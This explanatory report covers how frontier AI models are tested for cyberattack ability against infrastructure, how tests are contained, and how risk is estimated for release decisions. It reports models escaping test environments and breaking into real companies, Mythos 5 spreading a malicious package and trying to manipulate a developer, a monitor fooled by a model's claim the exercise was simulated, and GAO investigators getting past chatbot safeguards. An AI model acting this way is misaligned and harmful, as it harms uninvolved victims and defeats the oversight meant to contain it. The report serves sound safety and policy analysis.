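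Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built an AI agent, ALOHA, to reconstruct cyberattacks. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA turns the description into a series of actions, which it runs against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders then improve their protections and ALOHA attacks again. In a water-plant test, the attack had more than 100 steps and the work took three hours instead of the usual weeks, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

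PNNL writes that defending against the attack took three hours, while Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives three hours as PNNL's estimate of the time needed to reconstruct the attack. Anthropic's narrower version is more plausible, because to defend against the attack an operator would also have to repair the weaknesses and test the repairs.

The experiment took place in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview. When one of the tools PNNL supplied failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique on its own. But it was following a description of an attack and using tools that experts had built for it, so the result mainly shows how fast it could carry out the attack. Neither partner reports what happened to the simulated water.

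The partnership may be more useful to assessors than the result. Anthropic acknowledges that PNNL had a more realistic test environment than an AI company could get, and PNNL needed Anthropic's model. Under the same arrangement, PNNL could test whether an unreleased model can attack a plant without being given a description to follow.

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help run the grid. Its users want to know whether an attacker could make such a model behave incorrectly, not whether the model could attack the grid.

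### Frenos's study of attack planning

Frenos, an industrial security company, published a study in October 2026 of how well 10 AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models produced working plans in about 90% of attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The lower figures make it sound as if the best models did badly.

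Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that Frenos tested six frontier models, two American models with published weights, and two foreign ones. The six frontier models split into two groups with very different scores.

| Models | Attempts that produced a working plan |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| The other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
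| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The three leading models were far ahead of the rest, but the best foreign open-weight model still did better than half of the frontier models. A utility therefore cannot assume that only the most expensive products are dangerous. It would help to know how many of the failures were refusals, which might disappear if someone removed the model's safeguards.

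Frenos gave each model information about the target, the attacker's starting access, the available actions and the goal. An attacker on a real network would have to discover most of this information, as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory did. Each model had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers checked the plan in a simulation. Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos also stressed that it had not shown AI could choose targets and attack them without human direction.

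Only 2,520 of the study's 16,980 tests were attempts at a complete plan. Another 13,884 were single decisions, and 576 were simulated runs. The total therefore makes the study look larger than it is, but 2,520 attempts is still a large sample, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 89.5% and 31.9%.

Frenos also distinguished between coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model found a working plan at least once, and consistency, the share of attempts that worked. Coverage matters more for an attacker who can check plans before using them, because they can discard the bad ones. A novice might not know which plans to keep, so consistency better indicates how much the model would help someone without experience.

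Frenos used a simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have raised the scores. The company has a commercial interest in showing that AI can plan attacks on industrial networks, because it advertises a platform that simulates such attacks with the help of an AI agent (Frenos, 2026). Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Frenos withheld the models' names.

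The study tested released models, and only on planning. Its results can help decide which industrial tasks to test the next model on before launch, but they do not show how often any model could carry out an attack on a power grid.

### How Dragos checks its own software

Dragos, which makes software that monitors industrial networks, joined Project Glasswing and used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own products, because an intruder who broke into them would be inside the defences of a power or water company. When Dragos joined, its chief technology officer, Jon Lavender, noted that most AI-assisted searches for flaws had so far focused on IT systems.

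The difficulty was deciding which findings to believe. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* explains that a frontier model searching a large program will report hundreds of flaws, most of them wrong. It may have overlooked a login check, or assumed that the attacker was already an administrator. Dragos therefore presumes that each suspected flaw is false until it survives several attempts to disprove it. AI agents work through five stages:

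1. **Model:** agents map what an outsider can reach, which parts of the system trust each other, and what defences already exist.
2. **Hunt:** agents report every plausible flaw and may not filter their own findings.
3. **Refute:** other agents try to disprove each claim. They see where the flaw is supposed to be and how severe it might be, but not the argument for it, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway them. If they are unsure, they reject it.
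4. **Prove:** an agent has to demonstrate the flaw on an isolated copy of the product, three times from a clean start.
5. **Judge:** a final agent looks for exaggeration and hidden assumptions, and its criticism goes to the engineers unedited.

In its largest search, Dragos covered 63 collections of code in three days. The agents reported 2,094 suspected flaws and rejected about 79% of them, which left 440. They combined some of the remaining flaws into ten longer attacks. When Dragos tried these attacks on a running copy of the product, five worked completely, four worked in part and one failed. The agents had rated eight of the ten critical before this trial, but only two kept that rating.

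In separate tests on running products, Dragos reduced 1,174 initial reports to 313 distinct problems, and its agents demonstrated 86 of these on the device itself. Dragos says it has fixed all the flaws it identified. Publishing these figures advertises Dragos's thoroughness, but a security company also takes some risk by admitting that its own product had critical flaws.

In one test of Mythos Preview, Dragos used 748 agents and 68.7 million tokens but confirmed no flaws, because the account it had given the agents lacked permission to reach the code under test. After correcting the account, Dragos confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical, with 3.7 million tokens. An assessor who saw only the first run might have concluded that the model could not find serious flaws in the product. Dragos now recommends a cheap check that the test reaches its target before paying for the full run.

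Dragos also tested its method on six findings it already knew about. Each way of searching code had to rediscover at least four of them. One of the six turned out to be false. An agent tried the supposed attack on the software component involved and it did not work, so Dragos corrected its answer key.

Presuming that a reported flaw is false is right for engineers with little time, because every false report wastes their time. It is less suitable for estimating risk, because an agent that wrongly rejects a real flaw makes the model look less dangerous than it is, and an attacker loses little by trying a doubtful lead. An assessor could use the same stages but have people check a sample of the rejected claims to estimate how many were real.

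Dragos also gave the model source code and design documents, while an outside attacker would normally have only the finished program and public information. Finding a flaw in monitoring software does not require knowing how to damage a pump. The results show that Mythos Preview could help a supplier secure its products, and they suggest that it could help a capable attacker enter an industrial network. Finding out what the attacker could do once inside would require a test with a physical process.

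### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

The systems' owners authorised the tests described so far. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four public chatbots without telling their developers. GAO randomly assigned two of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk.

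The investigators triggered safeguards in all four chatbots, such as refusals and account suspensions, but bypassed them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* makes clear that the grid scenario concerned a physical attack. The scenario is therefore evidence about safeguards, not about whether a model can hack a control system. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so it is hard to judge how much the chatbots contributed. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. To measure how much the chatbots helped, GAO would have needed a second group working on the same scenarios without a chatbot.

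GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests could not support comparisons between products. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that OpenAI also said GAO had used an outdated version of ChatGPT. These are fair objections to using the results to measure current risk. But a single bypass is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO found one for every product it tried.

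GAO tested covertly, so it saw how the safeguards responded to someone who looked like any other user. Pre-release assessors cannot test this way, because a developer must know about a test to supply an unreleased model. Its staff may then watch the evaluator's account more closely than an ordinary customer's.

### How much of the evidence came before release

AISI describes its first tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model failed on Cooling Tower, as pre-deployment testing. Anthropic was still restricting access to the model when AISI tested the newer checkpoint and when Dragos searched its own products. PNNL, Frenos and GAO used models that were already publicly available. Booz Allen has not named its models, so outsiders cannot tell how widely available they were.

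The public evidence from before a general release therefore comes from tests of two checkpoints of one model on one simulated industrial range, and from a supplier's search of its own software. None of it tests physical damage. An operator judging the danger the next model poses to a water plant has to rely mostly on results from older or weaker models and on tests of network attacks.

Classified reviews may have gone further. CISA is one of the agencies leading the work under Executive Order 14409, and PNNL already runs a simulated water plant for CISA. If reconstructing a 100-step attack takes hours, a government team could test a new model on that plant well within the order's 30 days. The review framework is secret, so utilities cannot know whether anyone runs such a test.

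## Keeping the tests contained

A hacking test can turn into a real break-in. The evaluator gives the model attack tools, tells it to break into a computer, and often switches off the model's safeguards. Some evaluators also connect the model to the internet so that it can work like a real attacker. A model that strays outside the practice network is already looking for something to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even a rare mistake will eventually happen.

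In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' systems during such tests.

### OpenAI's own test

The first case to become public happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment with no direct internet access and broken into Hugging Face. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw, and nobody had left the internet open by mistake. They took answers to the test from one of Hugging Face's live databases, according to ComplexDiscovery, and the company's security team noticed the intrusion independently. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the summer's incidents, reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

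### Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these runs. All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the contractor that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

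In July, Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real website had the same name. In four runs the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

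In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other developers had used the same contractor. OpenAI (2026) said it learned from Irregular on 29 July that one of its models had exploited a real website, again because of a fictional name and an open connection. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular for a breach by its Muse Spark 1.1 model, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, but it does not name the evaluator, so it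 is unclear whether Irregular was involved.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in a single test scenario. That explanation fits the attacks on the company with the matching name but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each came from a different scenario. An open connection shared by several scenarios would explain Anthropic's cases better than one badly chosen name.

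Irregular also says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure is very reassuring, because testing a single model can take thousands of runs.

The real company with the matching name lacked several common protections, and Irregular says most frontier models could easily exploit it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Many small water utilities are just as poorly defended, so a test could accidentally break into one.

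### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts with seven models. In 10 of them, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 even tried to manipulate a real software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

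According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts against outsiders failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm. AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, far more often than in Irregular's. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted unsuccessful actions and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. But AISI's figure better indicates what can happen when a capable model works on a hard task with an open connection.

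### What went wrong in several of the tests

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else stopped the models. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the connections carefully enough beforehand, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. AISI's monitoring did raise an alarm, but by then some runs had been going for up to three days.

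The instructions also left gaps. In Irregular's tests, the prompts did not limit where Claude could look for its target, and being told it had no internet access gave Claude a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. AISI told its agents which networks they could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, which would make the factual claim false.

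Better instructions might not have been enough, because some of the models' behaviour was reckless. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly reversed that view in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models' output correctly described the exercise as a simulation.

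Irregular, by contrast, does not think the matching-name incident reveals anything notable about any model's behaviour. Anthropic's later view is more convincing, at least for Mythos 5, because it is based on experiments and is embarrassing to Anthropic. Anthropic still believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

The experiments also showed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Evaluators therefore need to check what an agent connects to as well as what it writes about its situation.

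### Who is responsible for a contractor's network

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight" and acknowledged that it had unintentionally left internet access on. Anthropic said the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

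Irregular built the environment and was best placed to make sure it was closed. But Anthropic supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards, wrote the inaccurate prompt, and held transcripts showing what had happened. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case went undetected for about seven months, until August.

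Both companies therefore share the blame. The victims, though, had no contract with either and could not have known that a test was under way. The fairest arrangement is probably to make the developer liable to the victims first, since it decides who gets a model without safeguards, and then let it recover any costs from the contractor. A contractor that ignored agreed limits would have a weaker case for splitting those costs with the developer.

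Contracts could at least make such failures easier to trace. The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the network access and safeguards in force. It also recommends that they warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test, and identify, on request, which past runs the fault affected. Irregular notified OpenAI quickly, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, but a customer should not have to depend on a contractor's goodwill for such a warning.

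Participants in a NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop took place in May, two months before the test incidents became public.

### The pause and the new rules for evaluators

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. It soon restarted its in-house tests with new protections, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed. Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's case, and OpenAI promised to review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards.

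Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should run offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and evaluators should verify the isolation before each evaluation. Evaluators should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents are more likely to look for a way around a task that is impossible. Each prompt must state the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits. Anthropic is preparing companion rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

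These checks are reasonable, but they take time. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that may involve thousands of simulations. If developers demand more preparation without giving evaluators earlier access, the evaluators will have to run fewer attempts or rush the checks. Smaller evaluators may also struggle to pay for secure environments and live monitoring, which could leave developers even more dependent on the few firms they already use.

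### The government's October practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits during training or testing. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term. The practices are meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so they apply directly to many pre-release hacking tests.

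Before a run starts, the organisation should assess the risk, and its senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, which makes the requirement practical for an evaluator with thousands of them. Agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Where possible, evaluators should use systems they discard after the test, so that anything an agent leaves behind is less likely to affect a later run or help another agent.

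During the run, evaluators should monitor both the model and the network, and keep the agents away from the monitoring systems and logs. They also need a way to stop agents quickly. The National Law Review describes practices for automatically shutting down an affected run, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agents obtained. Before restarting, the organisation should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

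After an incident, the organisation should notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised and make any legally required reports to CISA or law enforcement. The agencies also ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, the organisation should disclose the incident publicly as early as feasible. However, CAISSI has stopped publishing its own reports, so outsiders may learn little from what companies tell it in confidence.

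The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Including implicit limits is sensible because AISI had not spelled out how its agents could use the internet. The agencies' examples include the unauthorised operation of physical equipment, so an agent that opened a valve at a real water plant during a test would count even if it damaged no data.

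A strict list of approved addresses would probably have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests. It would have protected Hugging Face less reliably, because OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw. The agencies therefore advise organisations to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will often find weaknesses in them.

All ten practices are voluntary. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits. The TechRadar column, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are written for AI companies and do little to prepare potential victims. The criticism is fair even though the practices call for notifying victims, because companies often keep logs for only 90 days. An operator that learned of a break-in after four months,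 the time Google took to confirm Gemini's, might have no evidence left to examine.

### How much realism isolation costs

The strictest solution is to keep every test offline. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warned before these incidents that offline testing may be unrealistic, because real attackers usually have full internet access. Irregular makes the same argument and calls controlled access "at times critical". Irregular has an interest in defending its methods, but AISI, which does not sell evaluations, had also chosen to connect its agents to the internet.

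Testing a model offline does little to weaken the evidence when it succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra had no internet connection when it solved AISI's Zero Energy range on every attempt. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked only a tool or manual that an attacker could download in a minute. Evaluators can reduce this problem by copying common tools and documents onto the range before the test.

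They can also simulate parts of the outside world, as AISI did when it tested Astra for unrequested attacks, but they cannot be sure that the model would behave the same way on the real internet. A live connection would reduce that doubt but would expose people who have not agreed to take part to risk.

Evaluators should therefore start offline and add an outside connection only when a model has failed, the missing access could plausibly explain the failure, and a retest could change the release decision. They should approve each address in advance and have someone watching who can stop the run. Anthropic allows for such tests if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits. A test on a mock water plant should seldom need an outside connection, because the evaluator can supply the equipment manuals and keep the pumps and controllers on an isolated network.

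## From test results to a risk estimate and a release decision

Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company in three of ten attempts. Analysts cannot tell from this result alone how much more likely a blackout has become. That also depends on whether people who want to cause one can get the model, whether a lack of hacking skill has been stopping them, and how quickly the power company would notice the attack. Analysts consider these questions together through threat modelling, in which they describe a specific attack and work out where an AI model would change its course.

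### Describing the attack

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the Forum's member companies estimate risk. They usually start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and turn each one into a detailed scenario.

One scenario is a moderately skilled criminal gang that wants to extort money from a regional power company. The attacker matters because a state's hacking team would need less help from a model, while a novice might need help with everything. The target matters too. The company's ordinary office network connects to its control network at a few points.

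The analysts then list the stages of the attack. The forum recommends using an established list such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The gang has to enter the office network, take over the accounts it needs, cross into the control network, and operate the circuit breakers so that customers lose power.

Next, the analysts look for the stage where the model would help most. The forum advises concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps that defeat most attackers. If the gang can already buy stolen office passwords, it gains little from a model that writes better phishing emails, but it would gain a lot from one that can get it into a control network it has always failed to reach. Finally, they estimate the damage, including how many customers would lose power and for how long.

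Each test covers only some of these stages. AISI's range "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can take over accounts and move through an office network, but the model starts inside the network, so the result doesn't show whether it could get in. AISI's Cooling Tower tests whether a model can cross into industrial systems that nobody is defending. Neither result shows whether the gang could keep the power off.

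The forum also tells analysts to state their assumptions and update the threat model as attackers change their methods. If analysts had assumed the attacker was looking for industrial equipment, their threat model would not have covered the Monterrey intrusion.

### A simple estimate of yearly harm

Analysts can turn a scenario like this into a rough number:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × average damage per success

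The figures in this example are invented. Without the model, gangs attempt 20 such attacks a year across the country, and 2% succeed. With the model, they attempt 40, and 3% succeed.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 | Threat intelligence |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Cyber tests for some stages, operators' records and expert judgement for the rest |
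| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million | Operators' data on outages and repairs |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $60 million | |

The harm triples even though the chance of success rises by only half. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, which no hacking test measures. To estimate them, analysts need to know how many gangs are interested in attacking power companies and what has stopped them so far. Governments know more about this than developers do.

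A cyber test supplies only part of even the middle factor. The 2% is the product of the chances at each stage. For example, the gang might have a 40% chance of entering the office network, then a 50% chance of taking over the accounts, a 20% chance of crossing to the control network and a 50% chance of cutting the power. If a model raises the chance of crossing from 20% to 30%, the total rises to 3%.

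But if the gang knew so little about electricity that its chance of completing the last stage, cutting the power, was 1%, its overall chance would still be 1% even if a model made every earlier stage certain. So without evidence about the last stage, a perfect score on an office network could mean almost no risk to the grid or a great deal.

Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower also don't justify entering a 30% chance of crossing in the risk estimate. The range has no defenders, and ten attempts leave a wide uncertainty interval around the success rate.

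The other factors are at least as uncertain. If there could be 10 to 80 attempts, each with a 1% to 6% chance of success, and the damage per successful attack could be $10 million to $250 million, the risk estimate could be anywhere from $1 million to $1.2 billion. Average damage also doesn't show how losses are spread across attacks. An average of $50 million might mean that every successful attack costs about that much, or that 99 out of 100 cost nothing and one causes a $5 billion blackout. A government would prepare very differently for those two cases.

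### SaferAI's attempt to do this properly

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches. Two of the nine cover infrastructure, one for a small facility and one for a large facility. In both, a highly capable group moves from the facility's office network to its control systems and sabotages them.

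The researchers first estimated the harm if attackers got no real help from AI, mostly using data from before criminals had widely adopted it. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two public benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench. The second consists of real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

Experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. For each stage of an attack, they estimated the chance of success assuming the attacker had completed the previous stage. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from its range and multiplied the values together. This produces a spread of possible results, with extreme results rare because the factors seldom all reach their extremes together.

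Murray and colleagues recruited only nine of the 43 experts they approached, and those nine gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against a small business. For the other eight scenarios, including both infrastructure scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one person checked its estimates for implausible values.

The researchers compared simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody has made the same comparison for the infrastructure scenarios in this study, so the error there could be as large.

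The best AI of 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. According to the simulated experts, AI of that time could not help much with sophisticated exploits at the large facility, but an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Mythos completed every task in CyBench in 2026, so part of that hypothetical has since come true. In the infrastructure models, better AI also drew more groups towards large facilities, while successful attacks rose more at small ones.

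Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They count only economic losses, leave out how defenders would respond, and assume that attackers can use the AI's full abilities. They suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they omitted this factor because jailbreaks were still common. The estimates might therefore be too high for a model with strong safeguards. They might also be too low, because the simulated experts were so cautious.

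The researchers' decision to exclude hobbyists who attack power or water systems matters more for infrastructure. They excluded them because hobbyists generally cannot carry out such attacks, but people worry about AI partly because it might make these attacks possible. The method also struggles with this kind of change because it multiplies a baseline by the uplift from AI. If novices currently launch no attacks on uranium plants, the result is zero regardless of the uplift.

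Relying on experts is not in itself a reason to dismiss the method. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike reactor parts, can study their targets and choose the most damaging time to act. Still, written estimates can show two analysts that they agree about a model's hacking skill but disagree about the number of gangs, so they know what to investigate.

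Analysts can also revise written estimates as evidence comes in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends doing this with Bayesian networks, which link the factors by probabilities so that the result can be recalculated when one factor changes. SaferAI's models already use this structure. For example, when five US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-assisted scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers, an analyst could have raised the estimate of attempted attacks without changing the estimate of the model's ability.

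### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks, the policies they publish on severe risks, mostly set capability thresholds rather than calculate harm. These thresholds are levels of ability at which the developer must do more testing or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum explains the choice as a compromise. Expected harm is the right thing to limit, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. Ability is easier to measure than harm and a better guide to danger than computing power.

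Most frameworks consider whether a model can help people with limited skill carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can conduct a whole attack without human help. One of Microsoft's thresholds mentions infrastructure. A model reaches its "High" level if it gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure". Meta instead specifies an outcome, the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows the best security practices.

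Meta's threshold is easier to test than Microsoft's. A range like AISI's Zero Energy comes close to the scenario it describes, and the model either takes over the network or does not. To test Microsoft's threshold, an evaluator would ideally compare how well people attack a system with and without the model, then decide how much help counts as "meaningful". But Microsoft's threshold is closer to what a power company needs to know, because a model that meets Meta's could still be useless for attacking a substation.

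The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words like "significant" and "meaningful" leave the decision to each developer's judgement, and that it is still unclear how test performance translates into risk. It also notes that the frameworks generally give little attention to how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. That is a serious weakness for infrastructure, since foreign states are among the groups most likely to attempt a large blackout.

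*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On its 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best commitment from the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

All 12 developers in the review scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The review also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

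SaferAI set the criteria and gave the marks, and it favours numerical estimates of risk, so a developer that disagrees with that approach was bound to score poorly. SaferAI also judged companies on what they had promised, which may differ from what they do. But its main complaint is easy to check against the thresholds, and a power company could not predict from them which test score would stop a release.

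Vague wording, such as a promise to act "as appropriate," also makes it hard to show that a developer has broken its commitments. This matters legally because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic justified restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners mainly by pointing to serious flaws the model had already found in widely used software.

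Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. AISI had tested an early checkpoint before deployment, and several partners had been using the model on their own code for weeks. AISI's tests showed that the model could take over a small, undefended company network, but did not show that it could complete an attack on an industrial system. Those results gave a stronger reason to restrict the model to protect ordinary companies than to protect power stations. Restricting it for everyone was still reasonable, because power stations run ordinary software too.

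None of these outsiders could have blocked a general release. Anthropic made the decision and could have made the opposite one on the same evidence. Another company with the same test results and a greater need for revenue might have decided that a few filters were enough.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a different decision about Astra, a more capable model. In August it announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

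Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", but the rating describes what the model can do before safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a High or Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. The Critical level also requires safeguards during development, since the model could do damage before any customer has it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

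A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's evidence came mostly from its own tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in.

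OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts then watched it break into a browser and an operating system without guidance.

The outside evidence on this point was weaker. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, "Elite". A Critical rating would have been difficult to justify on Irregular's results alone. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, but readers have to trust tests that outsiders did not run.

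Neither the browser nor the operating system is an industrial product, and OpenAI had to judge whether its examples amounted to "many" critical systems. The rating shows that Astra could help someone break into a power company's computers, but not what would then happen at the circuit breakers. OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic scenarios, and says it considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. But its published threat model gives no probability for any scenario and no cost for the industrial one, so an outsider cannot tell whether "sufficiently" would allow the hypothetical $60 million a year or only $20 million.

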